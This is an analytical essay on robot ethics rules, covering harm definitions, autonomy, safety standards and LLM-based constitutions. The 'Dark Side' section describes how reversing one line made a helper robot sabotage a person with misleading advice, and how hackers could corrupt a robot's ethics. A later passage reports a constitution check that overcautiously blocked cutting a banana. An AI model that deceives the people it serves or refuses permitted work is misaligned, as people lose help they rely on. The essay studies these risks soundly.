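The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tried to define harm for a planning program, which works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Their paper, *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), concerned software agents that carry out tasks on a user's computer, where a typical harm is the loss of a file. Weld and Etzioni did not look for a general measure. They gave the user two ways to state what the program must protect:

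- "Dont-disturb" forbids the program to make a stated condition false. The condition might be that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape, in which case the program may delete files that have a backup but no others.
- "Restore" lets the program make a condition false for a while, as long as it makes the condition true again by the end. A program that decompresses a file to read it, for example, must compress it again afterwards.

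This replaces a vague quantity with a list of conditions that a program can check exactly, but anything missing from the list does not count as harm. A "dont-disturb" condition also does not distinguish large harms from small ones, so in a rescue, a condition that nobody gets bruised would forbid the collision that prevents the fall. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the program was the only cause of change in its world. Nobody in such a world walks into a hole by themselves, so their definition covers harm through action but not harm through inaction.

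A defender of the priority rule can reply that a robot only has to correctly rank the outcomes it can bring about, not measure all harm. Hardly anyone would dispute that a fall into a deep hole is worse than a bump.

I find that reply convincing for injuries of the same general kind, but it stops working when the harms are unlike each other.

A robot might have to choose between frightening someone and letting them risk a sprained ankle, or between a bruise and a public humiliation, and there is no agreed scale for comparing these harms. Dennis and Fisher noted that researchers do not agree on what should count as a single ethical feature. One system, for example, treats colliding with people and colliding with aircraft as separate features, although both concern safety. Without an agreed moral framework, they suggested, such reasoning can at best choose the right outcome most of the time.

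### When context changes what counts

Moral particularists doubt that any list of features could be enough. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature that favours an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but Dancy holds that this reason disappears altogether if they stole the book from a library.

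Ross would have said that the reason was still there but that a stronger one outweighed it. Particularism is as much an objection to the Andersons' method as to Asimov's laws, because every duty in GenEth always counts the same way, with harm counting against an action and respect for autonomy counting in its favour.

At the hole, the fact that a collision would prevent a fall counts in favour of the collision. If the person is jumping into a foam pit for fun, preventing the fall has no value. The rule could count injuries instead of falls, but it would then need exceptions for a boxer in the ring and a patient doing painful exercises. Particularists expect the exceptions to go on indefinitely.

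When two cases have the same scores but different answers, GenEth prompts the ethicist for a new feature or a finer scale. The Andersons tried this with a patient who does not respond to the reminder. Only a small benefit is at stake, as in the second case above, but this time the robot should notify the overseer. A believer in principles will say that the ethicist only has to name the difference between refusing and not responding, while a particularist will point out that the ethicist saw the right answer first and adjusted the principle afterwards.

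In 2006, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on examples of killing and letting die, without giving it any principles. The network gave plausible answers to new cases, but Guarini concluded that principles were also needed, partly because people use them to revise their earlier judgements.

The practical reply is that a robot with a narrow job faces few kinds of situation. Vanderelst and Winfield thought a complete and coherent set of rules might be impossible for a complex robot. But present robots have limited movements, senses and jobs, and it should be easier to write rules for being a good driver than for being a good person. The Andersons agreed, and added that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. Nallur also suggested developing ethics for particular domains as a first step.

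This reply is compatible with particularism. Dancy claims that the moral weight of a feature can change, but in a closed warehouse it may hardly ever do so. Driving is a poor example of such a setting, because a driver's reasons can come from any part of life. In one of the Andersons' six cases, a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, which the car can detect from the destination in its navigation system. The same car would not distinguish a parent speeding home to an injured child from an ordinary speeding driver.

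### An adult who accepts the risk

A robot that blocks someone's way to a place it has scored as dangerous overrides that person's choice. Weld and Etzioni raised this problem in 1994 by asking when an agent should prevent a human from harming herself.

Suppose a woman of eighty, of sound mind, wants to prune a tree from a stepladder. Her doctor has warned her about falls, but she has decided that the tree is worth the risk. Her home robot scores her danger at 3 on the ladder and 0 on the ground. Under the 2014 rule, the robot must take the action that leaves her least unsafe, so it blocks the ladder. If she tells it to move, a robot with Asimov's ranking will refuse, because preventing harm comes before obedience. The same reasoning will apply tomorrow, and to the bath and the stairs.

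The scores leave out the pleasure she takes in her garden. A designer could add that, since it is a consequence of letting her climb, but her consent is harder to add. A fall would injure her just as badly whether or not she had accepted the risk, so comparing predicted injuries does not show whether she consented. Writing about the consequence engine, Dennis and Fisher similarly argued that simulation can predict outcomes for safety but is not an effective way to establish risks to free will and autonomy.

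They suggested that the robot may need to find out what the person wants before deciding whether to intervene. For example, people are allowed to smoke in their own homes, although society works hard to warn them about the dangers. A home robot could confirm that its owner knows the dangers of smoking and then let her smoke. Likewise, the robot at the ladder could give one warning and move aside. Winfield's group built a simple version of this, in which a proxy human could acknowledge a warning and carry on.

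"If she understands the risk and accepts it, do not intervene" is an if-then rule, so the autonomy objection shows that the priority rule lacks a condition but doesn't settle whether ethics fits into rules. That condition would be hard for a robot to check. In medical ethics, a patient's decision is fully autonomous if she makes it intentionally, with enough understanding of the likely consequences, and without too much interference from outside pressure, pain, medication or irrational fear. A nurse might need a long conversation to establish all that. Hearing the patient say "I understand" is not enough, because someone with dementia may say it as clearly as anybody else.

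Weighing duties does not automatically solve the problem. The Andersons assumed that the patient in their medication example was a competent adult, yet their principle still has the robot challenge her refusal whenever this would prevent harm. The robot does so only by reminding her again or emailing the overseer, both much milder than blocking her way. A priority rule based only on injuries does not distinguish mild interventions from forceful ones, so a robot following it will block a person even when a warning would work almost as well.

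Mill discussed a case much like the hole in *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, others may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain, Mill thought they should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious or too absorbed to think. This seems about right for robots too. Someone who walks towards a hole without looking has probably not chosen to fall in, and an unnecessary interruption delays them by a few seconds. The woman with the ladder has made a choice, and the robot would override it every time she went into the garden.

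### A robot with interests of its own

The objections so far concern what the rule does to people, but the rule might also wrong the robot. In Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), bullies order a robot called Andrew to take off his clothes and then dismantle himself. The Second Law requires him to obey, and the First Law stops him from defending himself in any way that might hurt them. A human friend arrives in time to save him.

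Susan Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* (2005), argued that imposing the laws on a robot like Andrew was immoral. He satisfies most, if not all, of philosophers' proposed tests for moral standing, which means that others must consider him for his own sake. Bentham's test was the capacity to suffer, and Kant's was self-consciousness. Michael Tooley held that a being can have a right only if it can have an interest that the right would serve, and Andrew wants to be free. Anderson compared his position to slavery, as Asimov had meant readers to.

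*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, argues more generally that an artificial being deserves moral consideration similar to that of humans if it does not differ from them in any morally relevant way. Creating such a being, they argue, does not weaken people's duties to it and probably adds some, like those of a parent to a child. They later proposed that designers give such a being a proper appreciation of its own value. A strict priority rule does the reverse, because it would require Andrew to destroy himself to save a stranger from a sprained ankle, a sacrifice nobody would ask of a human lifeguard.

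In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025), Schwitzgebel rejected the idea of avoiding the problem by making the robot enjoy its subordinate position. In his view, a class of persons created to delight in putting human interests before their own would be something like a race of willing slaves.

All these arguments depend on the robot having moral standing, and most proposed tests for moral standing require it to have experiences or desires of its own. Nobody has offered any reason to think the e-puck or the NAO has either. Their danger scores are numbers in a program, and when one of the robots breaks, its owner bears the loss.

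The condition may be very hard to check for more sophisticated robots. Anderson pointed out that a sceptic could dismiss any behaviour, however convincing, as the result of programming. She recommended starting with programs that advise people on ethical questions, since an adviser does not need to know whether its own interests count. A robot that acts on ethical principles does need to know, and a priority rule settles this in advance by putting the robot last. Schwitzgebel and Garza advised designers not to make systems whose moral status is unclear. Designers who followed this advice could install a priority rule in machines that clearly have no standing without wronging anyone.

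Anderson also made an argument that applies to machines without moral standing. Kant thought that people have no direct duties to animals but should still treat them kindly, because someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people too. By the same reasoning, laws that let people abuse a humanlike robot may encourage them to abuse each other. In a note to the journal version, *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007), Anderson conceded that the laws strictly give humans neither permissions nor obligations, but thought it natural to read them as permitting the abuse of robots.

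Whether abusing robots makes people crueller to each other is an empirical question, and Anderson's evidence was a scene in a story. Her example also depends on obedience, because the bullies can threaten Andrew only if the Second Law outranks the Third. The 2014 rule contains no duty to obey, so a robot that followed it could drive away if this left nobody in danger. Kant's argument is a good reason not to make robots obey every order, but it does not count against a robot that risks damage to stop someone from falling.

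## The view that robots should be safe and people should carry the ethics

Nobody can sensibly hold an e-puck or a NAO responsible for an accident, because neither can regret it, pay for it or understand what went wrong. Some engineers and philosophers conclude that ethical choices should stay with the people who design, sell, operate and regulate robots, and that the robots only need to be safe. On this view, a fence should protect the person at the hole, and whoever left the hole open is to blame if that person falls in.

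### Laws for the people who deploy robots

Robin Murphy works on robots for disaster response, and David Woods studies how people and automated systems fail together. In *Beyond Asimov*, they replaced Asimov's laws with three of their own. In paraphrase:

1. People must not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
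2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and does not break the other two laws.

Their First Law applies to a person, such as a site manager, who must deal with the open trench before switching the robot on. Their Second Law makes a robot's response depend on who is asking, instead of requiring it to obey everyone. A robot on a building site should stop when a passer-by shouts, but the passer-by shouldn't be able to send it on an errand. Under this law, the bullies in "The Bicentennial Man" would have had no authority to make Andrew dismantle himself.

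The Third Law requires designers to provide for the robot's own safety, since a wrecked robot is no use to the people relying on it. The condition about handing over control reflects experience with aircraft, where an autopilot may disengage suddenly and leave the pilot with a plane already in trouble.

Handing over control takes time, though. In the 2014 trial, robot A reached the proxy human less than two seconds after predicting the fall. A remote operator could hardly have understood the scene in that time, let alone steered the robot. So someone has to decide in advance whether the robot should attempt a rescue. Murphy and Woods's laws would allow a company to deploy a robot with a rescue rule if it could show that the robot met the highest standards with the rule installed.

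The UK's *Principles of Robotics* (2011) came from a meeting that two research councils organised in 2010. Winfield was one of the authors. The five principles, again in paraphrase, are:

- Robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design them mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
- Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with people's rights, including privacy.
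- Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Robots are manufactured objects, and designers should not use a deceptive appearance to exploit vulnerable people.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Winfield took the principle about deception seriously. He told Create Digital that he got "very angry" with colleagues who build lifelike androids, because the androids look more intelligent than they are. He also saw such principles as a first step towards formal standards. According to Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*, he later joined the British working group that drafted BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots.

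Two years after the principles appeared, Winfield called for ethical robots. There is no contradiction in this. When robot A drove towards the proxy human, the responsible agents were the people who had programmed it, and a manufacturer that installed a priority rule would likewise be responsible for the results. So would one that left the rule out, at least morally. (Legally the two are unequal, because the law in England and most of the United States imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger, so a company has more to fear from a collision than from a fall that its robot failed to prevent.)

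The claim that people are responsible therefore does not imply that robots should have no ethical rules. A critic also has to show either that the rule is unnecessary or that it makes the robot more dangerous.

### Does a safe robot need ethics as well?

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, reviewed attempts to build ethical robots in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017). She found that the robots worked only in narrowly constrained settings, and that researchers often used the word "ethical" for behaviour that was more about safety than ethics. This fits the 2014 rescue, in which robot A moved into the proxy human's path and the proxy's ordinary obstacle avoidance turned it away from danger.

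Sharkey considered whether researchers should keep trying to give robots moral competence or people should avoid putting robots in situations that demand it. She saw some value in both but judged the second more responsible.

Sharkey's advice is easiest to follow when choosing jobs for robots. A hospital, for example, can decide not to let a robot choose which patient to treat. The advice is harder to follow for accidents, because nobody chooses to give the robot those decisions. A delivery robot may just be passing when somebody walks towards a hole. Sharkey could reply that a delivery trolley might also be there, and nobody expects moral competence from a trolley. That seems right for a simple machine, but less so for one that has detected the person, predicted the fall and could easily have shouted.

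Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?* (2019), a blog post responding to Sharkey, shares some of her reservations but supports continuing the research. It argues that trying to build ethical robots may teach people something about ethics, whether or not anyone uses the robots to make decisions. The dithering robot is a good example. Sharkey acknowledged this benefit too, so the disagreement is about laboratory research, and both sides could easily agree to keep ethical robots out of public use.

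Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins made the most systematic case against moral machines in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They thought that machine ethicists had the burden of proof and had not met it. They rejected the usual arguments that moral machines would prevent harm, earn public trust, resist misuse, reason better than people and help people understand morality. Preventing harm, they argued, requires safe machines, and engineers can make a machine safe without giving it any moral reasoning.

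Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguished working in a morally charged setting from being responsible for moral decisions. A guide dog leads a blind person across busy roads, where a mistake could kill them both, but nobody concludes that the dog needs a theory of ethics. They wanted the development of commercial moral machines to stop until someone gave better reasons for it.

Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan reviewed the same arguments in *Making moral machines* (2021) and reached the opposite conclusion. They held that there are strong reasons to keep developing such machines responsibly, and that robots will need moral skills as they become more involved in people's social lives.

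Safety might not be enough for a care robot. If the robot hears a thud from a bathroom and the patient inside doesn't answer, opening the door could save her life or intrude on her for no reason. Limits on the robot's speed or force don't help it choose. Its designers can write a policy for such cases, but a sensible policy will depend on what the robot hears, how frail the patient is and what she has asked for. The robot will then have to weigh privacy against safety on the spot, whether or not anyone calls that ethics.

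Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have a stronger case when the robot's task is to keep someone from falling into a hole. Preventing a fall looks like an ordinary safety function, similar to the automatic emergency braking in many cars, which predicts a collision and intervenes without waiting for the driver. Hardly anyone describes the brakes as a moral agent. If a rescue rule is another safety function, it needs no special ethical justification, and the objection to *moral* machines no longer applies to it.

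But braking removes energy from a dangerous situation, whereas the rescue robot moves towards a person. A safety engineer cares much more about this difference than about whether the robot counts as ethical.

### Limits that hold whatever the software decides

In his 2025 talk, Winfield gave the blunt plastic knife that comes with airline food as an example of an implicit ethical agent. The knife is fairly harmless whoever holds it and whatever they intend. Safety engineers try to give robots the same property.

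Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard by design, for instance with a lighter arm, weaker motors or rounded edges. If a hazard remains, they add protective functions, such as a scanner that stops the robot when somebody comes too close. These functions run on dedicated safety hardware or tightly controlled software, separate from the program that plans the robot's movements. Under ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, an emergency stop takes priority over every other control. The stop will therefore still work even if the planning software is faulty.

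| Type of robot | International standard | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care | ISO 13482 | Published in 2014; a later revision project widened its scope to service robots |
| Industrial | ISO 10218, in two parts | Revised in 2025, with requirements for robots that share a workspace with people |
| Humanoid and other balancing robots in industry | ISO 25785-1 | Drafting began in 2025 |

Such a limit is useful only if the planning software cannot bypass it. If a priority rule lets a robot collide with someone whenever its simulator predicts that avoiding the collision would be worse, the limit is only as reliable as the simulator.

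#### A rescue can sometimes stay within the limits

The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because the standards allow some contact. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, limits the force a robot may apply to different parts of the body. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons when the robot presses steadily against someone, and twice that for a brief bump.

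Suppose an adult weighing 75 kilograms walks into a robot at 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking speed. Stopping them in half a second takes an average force of 75 × 1.4 / 0.5 = 210 newtons, which is above the steady limit but below the brief one. Stopping them in a quarter of a second takes 420 newtons, which is above both. The calculation is rough, since most people would stop themselves as soon as they felt the robot, but it suggests that a gentle rescue might comply with the limits and an abrupt one would not.

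A designer could therefore allow the robot to shout, step into the person's path and accept light contact, but never to exceed the limits on speed and force. Some people would still fall when a harder push could have saved them, but a mistaken rescue would be a nuisance and seldom an injury. The Bristol robots already worked roughly this way, because they kept their obstacle avoidance on during the rescues.

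#### How reliable would an override have to be?

A robot allowed to exceed the limits would need far better evidence. Engineers grade protective functions by how often they fail dangerously. A common grade for industrial robots, performance level d, requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

The 2014 consequence engine made a new decision every half-second, or 7,200 an hour. To match that grade, it could make at most about one dangerous mistake in 7 billion decisions. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for one robot.

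The comparison is too strict for the rescue robot, because most of its decisions would involve nobody in danger and many mistaken collisions would hurt no one. The override might also prevent falls that an ordinary safety function would allow. Still, 33 trials with two proxy humans and five trials with a NAO provide far too little evidence to meet even a looser standard.

Humanoids make it harder to achieve the ideal of a safety limit that needs no intelligent software. A robot arm usually becomes safe when its power is cut, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. To stop safely, it has to keep balancing or choose where and how to fall. Some of its safety therefore depends on active control, which is a reason for ISO to draft a separate standard for balancing robots. Engineers can still make the emergency-stop controller much simpler than a consequence engine.

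### The "Dark Side" experiment

Vanderelst and Winfield make a different argument, that a robot able to help people is also well equipped to harm them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* begins with an imaginary robot called Walter, with X-ray vision, that accompanies a woman playing a shell game against a swindler. Walter can see which cup hides the ball and stops her when she is about to pick the wrong one.

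The two roboticists built a version of this game with two NAO robots, one of which acted as a proxy human. The arena floor had two response buttons, left and right, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. In each trial, one button was correct and the other wrong, and only the assistant robot had information about which was which. The experimenters chose which button the proxy human would walk towards.

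About once a second, the assistant's Ethical Layer considered five actions:

- do nothing
- walk to the left button
- walk to the right button
- point to the left button
- point to the right button

To predict the results, the layer first worked out where the proxy human was going by picking the button that best matched its direction of movement. It then projected both robots' paths for each action, much as in the earlier NAO experiments. If the assistant pointed to a button, the layer assumed that the proxy would abandon its own choice and go there.

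The distance formula and the 0.2 margin for intervening also stayed the same, but the wrong button now counted as the danger. A robot therefore scored 0.076 for ending up on the wrong button and almost exactly 1 for ending up well away from it.

One line of code combined the two robots' scores into a total. The experimenters changed only that line:

| Version | Total for each action | Proxy human heads for the correct button | Proxy human heads for the wrong button |
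|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Proxy human's score | Robot does nothing | Robot points to the correct button and the proxy switches |
| Competitor | Robot's own score | Robot walks to the correct button and blocks the proxy | Robot walks to the correct button and lets the proxy carry on |
| Saboteur | Minus the proxy human's score | Robot points to the wrong button and the proxy switches | Robot does nothing |

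Vanderelst and Winfield called the three versions ethical, competitive and aggressive, and presented three runs of each situation. The aggressive version differs from the ethical one by a minus sign. This reversal gives leaving the proxy on the wrong button a score of −0.076 and leaving it on the correct button a score of about −1, so the robot chooses to leave it on the wrong one. The robot gains nothing from this and never goes to the correct button itself.

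The competitor is the more interesting version for a priority rule. It has the same knowledge and makes the same predictions as the helper, but it puts itself first, while the helper puts the person first and ignores its own outcome. A designer who makes a robot rank people above robots has therefore built nearly everything needed to reverse that ranking.

However, the scoring rewards distance from the wrong button and gives no points for pressing the correct one. A robot standing a metre from the wrong button already scores 0.9994, so winning the game can add less than a thousandth of a point. The competitor goes for the correct button only because the layer picks the highest total, no matter how small the lead, so its preference for winning is close to a tie-break.

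The sabotage was also unusually easy because the experimenters had programmed the proxy to follow the robot's advice. A person who lost two games by following that advice would probably stop listening. Sabotage would work much better on someone who cannot check the result, such as a patient who relies on a robot to hand over the right tablets.

Vanderelst and Winfield called their results "hardly surprising", since a robot needs the same predictions to help someone as to harm them. They are right, and the experiment is better understood as a vivid demonstration than as a test that might have failed.

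### Makers, users and hackers

Vanderelst and Winfield listed three ways in which a real robot's ethics might go wrong.

"The Dark Side of Ethical Robots" warns that an unscrupulous manufacturer could build in unethical behaviour subtler than anything in the experiment to make money from naive or vulnerable users. It compares this with Volkswagen, whose cars cheated in emissions tests. It finds no technical remedy, but suggests that fear of exposure would deter most companies and that standards such as BS 8611 would help a little.

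Users or support engineers could make a robot behave unacceptably by changing its ethical settings, whether by mistake or on purpose. Vanderelst and Winfield's remedy was to have no adjustable settings. This would give up adjustable ethics, which they had earlier presented as an advantage of the Ethical Layer. It would also stop the woman with the stepladder from telling her robot once and for all that she accepts the risk of a fall.

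Vanderelst and Winfield considered hackers the most serious danger. Someone who broke into the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars could turn the cars into weapons. A company could encrypt the rules, or have each robot check them against a secure server and switch its ethics off if the check failed. The researchers doubted either measure would stop a determined attacker, who might steal the keys.

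If a robot in this scheme loses its ethics, it falls back to operating as an ordinary robot, which is acceptable only if the ordinary robot is already safe. It would no longer rescue anyone, but its safety constraints would still protect people from it.

### Are explicit rules easier to corrupt?

Vanderelst and Winfield accepted that cars without ethical rules are also vulnerable to hackers, but claimed that turning such a car into a weapon is far harder. Explicit ethics concentrates a robot's behaviour in a small number of rules, which they argued makes the robot "uniquely vulnerable".

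The experiment does not test this claim. It had no comparison robot without explicit rules, and it involved no hacking, since the experimenters edited their own program with full access and complete knowledge of how it worked. Getting that access is usually the hard part for a real attacker, and a priority rule does not make it easier.

An attacker who already has access can also use a tiny change to corrupt a much simpler robot, one that has no ethics and makes no predictions. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a cart with two light sensors, each wired to the motor on its own side. The cart turns away from a lamp. If someone crosses the two wires, it turns towards the lamp and speeds up until they collide. Many robots avoid obstacles in a similar way, so reversing the sign of the steering command could make them steer towards people.

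The Ethical Layer does widen the range of harms a robot can do. The crossed-wire cart can only ram things, while the saboteur can mislead someone because it contains a model of where people are going and how they will react to advice. An attacker who wanted an ordinary robot to mislead people would have to write that model first.

Most of the danger therefore comes from the robot's ability to predict what people will do, and adding an ethical rule increases it only a little. This weakens the case for leaving the rule out of a driverless car, which must predict pedestrians' movements to avoid hitting them, with or without the rule. An attacker with access to the car's software could then add the missing line of code. The argument is stronger for a simple machine, such as a floor-cleaning robot, that could work without any model of people.

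Keeping the rules together also helps defenders, because a short list is easier to check for tampering than decisions scattered through a large program. An engineer who has formally verified one version can compare the installed copy with it and would immediately spot an added minus sign.

The set-up also bears on their claim, because the changed line was in the ethical code, while the robots' obstacle avoidance lay outside it and stayed the same in all three versions. The saboteur never walked towards the proxy human, but if it had, its obstacle avoidance should have stopped it about half a metre away. Changing the line made the robot give bad advice without removing the safety constraint that kept it from knocking the proxy over.

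The hacking argument is weak against ethical rules in general but strong against a rule that can override safety constraints, because a corrupted rule can do only what the rest of the robot's design permits. If the priority rule has to respect the limits on speed and force, a hacker who reverses it can make the robot rude or deceitful but cannot make it exceed those limits. If the rule may override the limits in an emergency, the hacker can declare an emergency at any time and override them too.

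### Winfield's change of mind

In 2014 Winfield was testing his first ethical robot, and in his 2016 World Economic Forum talk he asked whether people were morally compelled to build such robots. In the first version of the "Dark Side" paper, from the same year, Vanderelst and Winfield still explicitly advocated ethical robots and called them a "pragmatic solution", provided that laws and regulators prevented misuse.

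The 2018 version reports the same three experiments but is much more negative. It concludes that, even with strong governance, the risk of someone compromising a robot's ethics raises "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield explained that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but that he was now "not so sure".

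The experiments appear in both versions of the paper, so they cannot explain Winfield's published change of mind. The 2018 version mainly added a discussion of makers, users and hackers, including the claim that explicit rules make a robot uniquely vulnerable. His change of mind therefore rests largely on the part of the paper with the least evidence.

By June 2025 Winfield had moved further toward this view, at least in his choice of title, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*. He still presented the 2014 trials with evident pride as the world's first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot, but he doubted that anyone would put one to real use for some years.

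His reversal is persuasive because he had reason to defend his own invention. But it does not show that the rescue was a mistake, since the 2018 conclusion concerns safety-critical machines such as cars, where a corrupted rule could kill many people. A slow, light robot that carries hospital supplies could do far less damage, so a sensible policy might well treat the two differently.

### China's plan for a mandatory standard

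China is turning the view that people should carry the ethics into regulation. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. The public consultation runs from 3 to 9 December and covers the plan to write the standard, so the detailed requirements could still change (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, reporting for the state news agency Xinhua).

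Most of the planned requirements concern privacy and emotional attachment. The whole time it is switched on, a humanoid would have to make clear that it is a robot. It would also have to get the user's confirmation before intimate contact and have a single control that turns off its emotional mode. It would not be allowed to encourage people to become emotionally dependent on it.

The standard would also set duties for developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. Each robot would carry a unique identifier that nobody can alter, so that investigators could trace an ethics incident to whoever is responsible (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). This is close to the last of the UK's *Principles of Robotics*, but with legal force.

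An identifier can show whose robot knocked somebody over. To learn why the robot moved, investigators also need a record of what it detected and decided, like the one in Bremner and colleagues' ethical black box. The ministry has proposed eight other mandatory standards for humanoids at the same time, and according to Stan, one covers data recording. Electrical and mechanical safety have their own standards, so the plan keeps physical limits separate from ethics.

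Neither news report mentions a clause that ranks human safety above the robot's own or obliges a robot to rescue anybody. The nearest equivalent is in a separate guideline on research into intelligent robots, which China's science ministry issued on 30 November. In *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*, a People's Daily report, 谷 (2026) describes the guideline as a reference for researchers and their institutions. Under the guideline, intelligent robots must not harm human life, and people must keep final control over what the robots do.

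As reported, this resembles Asimov's First Law without the clause about inaction, so a robot that stood still while someone fell into a hole would comply.

Li Tao, an expert at Nankai University, did find a ranking in the guideline, telling the state-run Science and Technology Daily that "putting people first" means human safety takes priority when it conflicts with technical efficiency (刘, 2026, *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*). That is Li's interpretation, and it concerns a different choice from the one at the hole. It would stop a company from making a robot faster if that endangered the people around it, but it leaves open whether the robot should risk damage to help someone.

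The guideline puts more emphasis on human control. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) describes a "principle of human primacy", which requires developers to give people ways to intervene, take over, and suspend or end what a robot is doing. Murphy and Woods had asked for smooth transfers of control in 2009. For highly autonomous robots, the guideline also calls for defined points at which a person must confirm a decision (温, *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, 2026).

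Asking a person to confirm an action makes sense before a robot lifts a patient or gives someone medicine, but it would take too long in a rescue that has to start within two seconds. Developers could instead have a person approve a narrow rescue behaviour for a particular site in advance, including the robot's top speed and the force it may use. The robot would then decide only whether the approved conditions applied, and the person who signed the approval would be answerable for those conditions.

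## The view that learned models should apply written principles

Every rule described so far consists of code or of numbers chosen in advance. Roboticists said in 2009 that they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that this objection was out of date. A large language model can apply a rule in ordinary English to a situation described in words, and many such models also accept pictures from a robot's camera.

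The robot's software uses such rules as a constitution by putting the whole list in front of each question it sends to the model.

### Checking an action against a constitution

Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, designed the check like this:

1. The software sends the model the constitution, a camera image, a short description of the robot's situation and a proposed action.
2. It asks whether the action violates the constitution.
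3. The model answers true or false. It can also give a reason, cite the relevant rule and suggest a fix.

In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered that this broke the rule about dealing with hazards and suggested turning the stove off first.

A language model has learned about many kinds of injury from its training text, so a rule as loose as "avoid harm" can cover hot stoves, nut allergies and knives pointing at people without anyone giving the robot a danger score for each. Winfield hoped that a robot could deal with hazards nobody had listed, and this comes much closer to that than the Bristol robots did.

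The drawback is that the rule's meaning now depends on the model. A model checker could cover every case for the precedence filter, but nobody can list every image and sentence a robot might encounter. During a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues' system correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, but it also refused to let someone cut a banana, because the constitution protected fragile items.

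The same constitution may help one model and hinder another, whereas a coded precedence filter would return the same answer on any computer. On questions about everyday accidents, Asimov's three laws raised GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people from 90.6% to 92.0% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 89.7% to 87.6%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

#### The check at the hole

Like Arkin's governor, the check can only approve or reject an action. A robot near the hole would therefore also need something like the Ethical Layer's generation module to give the model the options "stand still" and "step into the person's path".

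With Asimov's First Law as the constitution, the model might well reject both actions, because a yes-or-no question about one action doesn't require it to compare outcomes, whereas the 2014 rule did. Sermanet and colleagues reduced this problem with a version of the prompt that has the model list desirable and undesirable alternatives before it answers. The alternative the model suggests could also be a rescue, if the robot's software were set up to act on it.

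### Generating, merging and amending rules

Sermanet and colleagues derived rules from particular dangers, rather than starting with general laws as Asimov did. They took ordinary photographs of homes and offices and had a model suggest a hazardous addition to each, such as a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table. An image generator added the hazard to the picture. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. One of these rules forbids the robot from pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

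The same process supplied many of the questions for the ASIMOV benchmark, a test of whether models recognise undesirable actions. Other questions came from ethical dilemmas and from 338,265 injuries that US hospital emergency departments recorded in 2023. The test portion contains 2,273 instructions, and people labelled about half of them.

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) applied a similar method to science fiction. They had a language model recall important decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 films, television programmes, novels and scientific books. From these it generated 9,056 questions, 53,384 possible answers and more than 13,000 rules. The model recalled some plots incorrectly, but this hardly matters for a test that only needs difficult decisions.

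A constitution of 13,000 rules would be unwieldy and full of repetition. To merge the rules, the researchers considered them one at a time:

1. The model looks for ethical problems in the new rule and discards the rule if it finds any.
2. It compares the new rule with each rule already in the constitution. If two overlap, it keeps the more important one.
3. When the constitution is complete, it sorts the rules by importance.

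The process accepted 128 rules, about 6% of the candidates, and rejected 1,446 for overlapping and 579 for ethical problems. The sorting doesn't produce a strict ranking, because the check determines only whether an action violates the constitution and doesn't specify which rule takes priority when two conflict.

Amending deals with exceptions. The model looks for a case in which a rule gives a bad result, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats. When the model amended Asimov's First Law, it found that a robot surgeon might refuse a life-saving operation because surgery injures the patient. The amended law required the robot to minimise harm, much as the 2014 rule does.

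A rule generated from the play *R.U.R.* forbade violence against humans except in immediate self-defence. By the fifth amendment, the model had labelled this exception a loophole and forbidden any self-defence that risked harming a human. The amended rule puts a person's safety strictly above the robot's, although nobody had asked for that ranking. It is also extreme, because a robot following it would let someone destroy it rather than risk scratching them. The rule covers only harm that the robot itself might cause, so it would not require the robot to risk damage to rescue someone.

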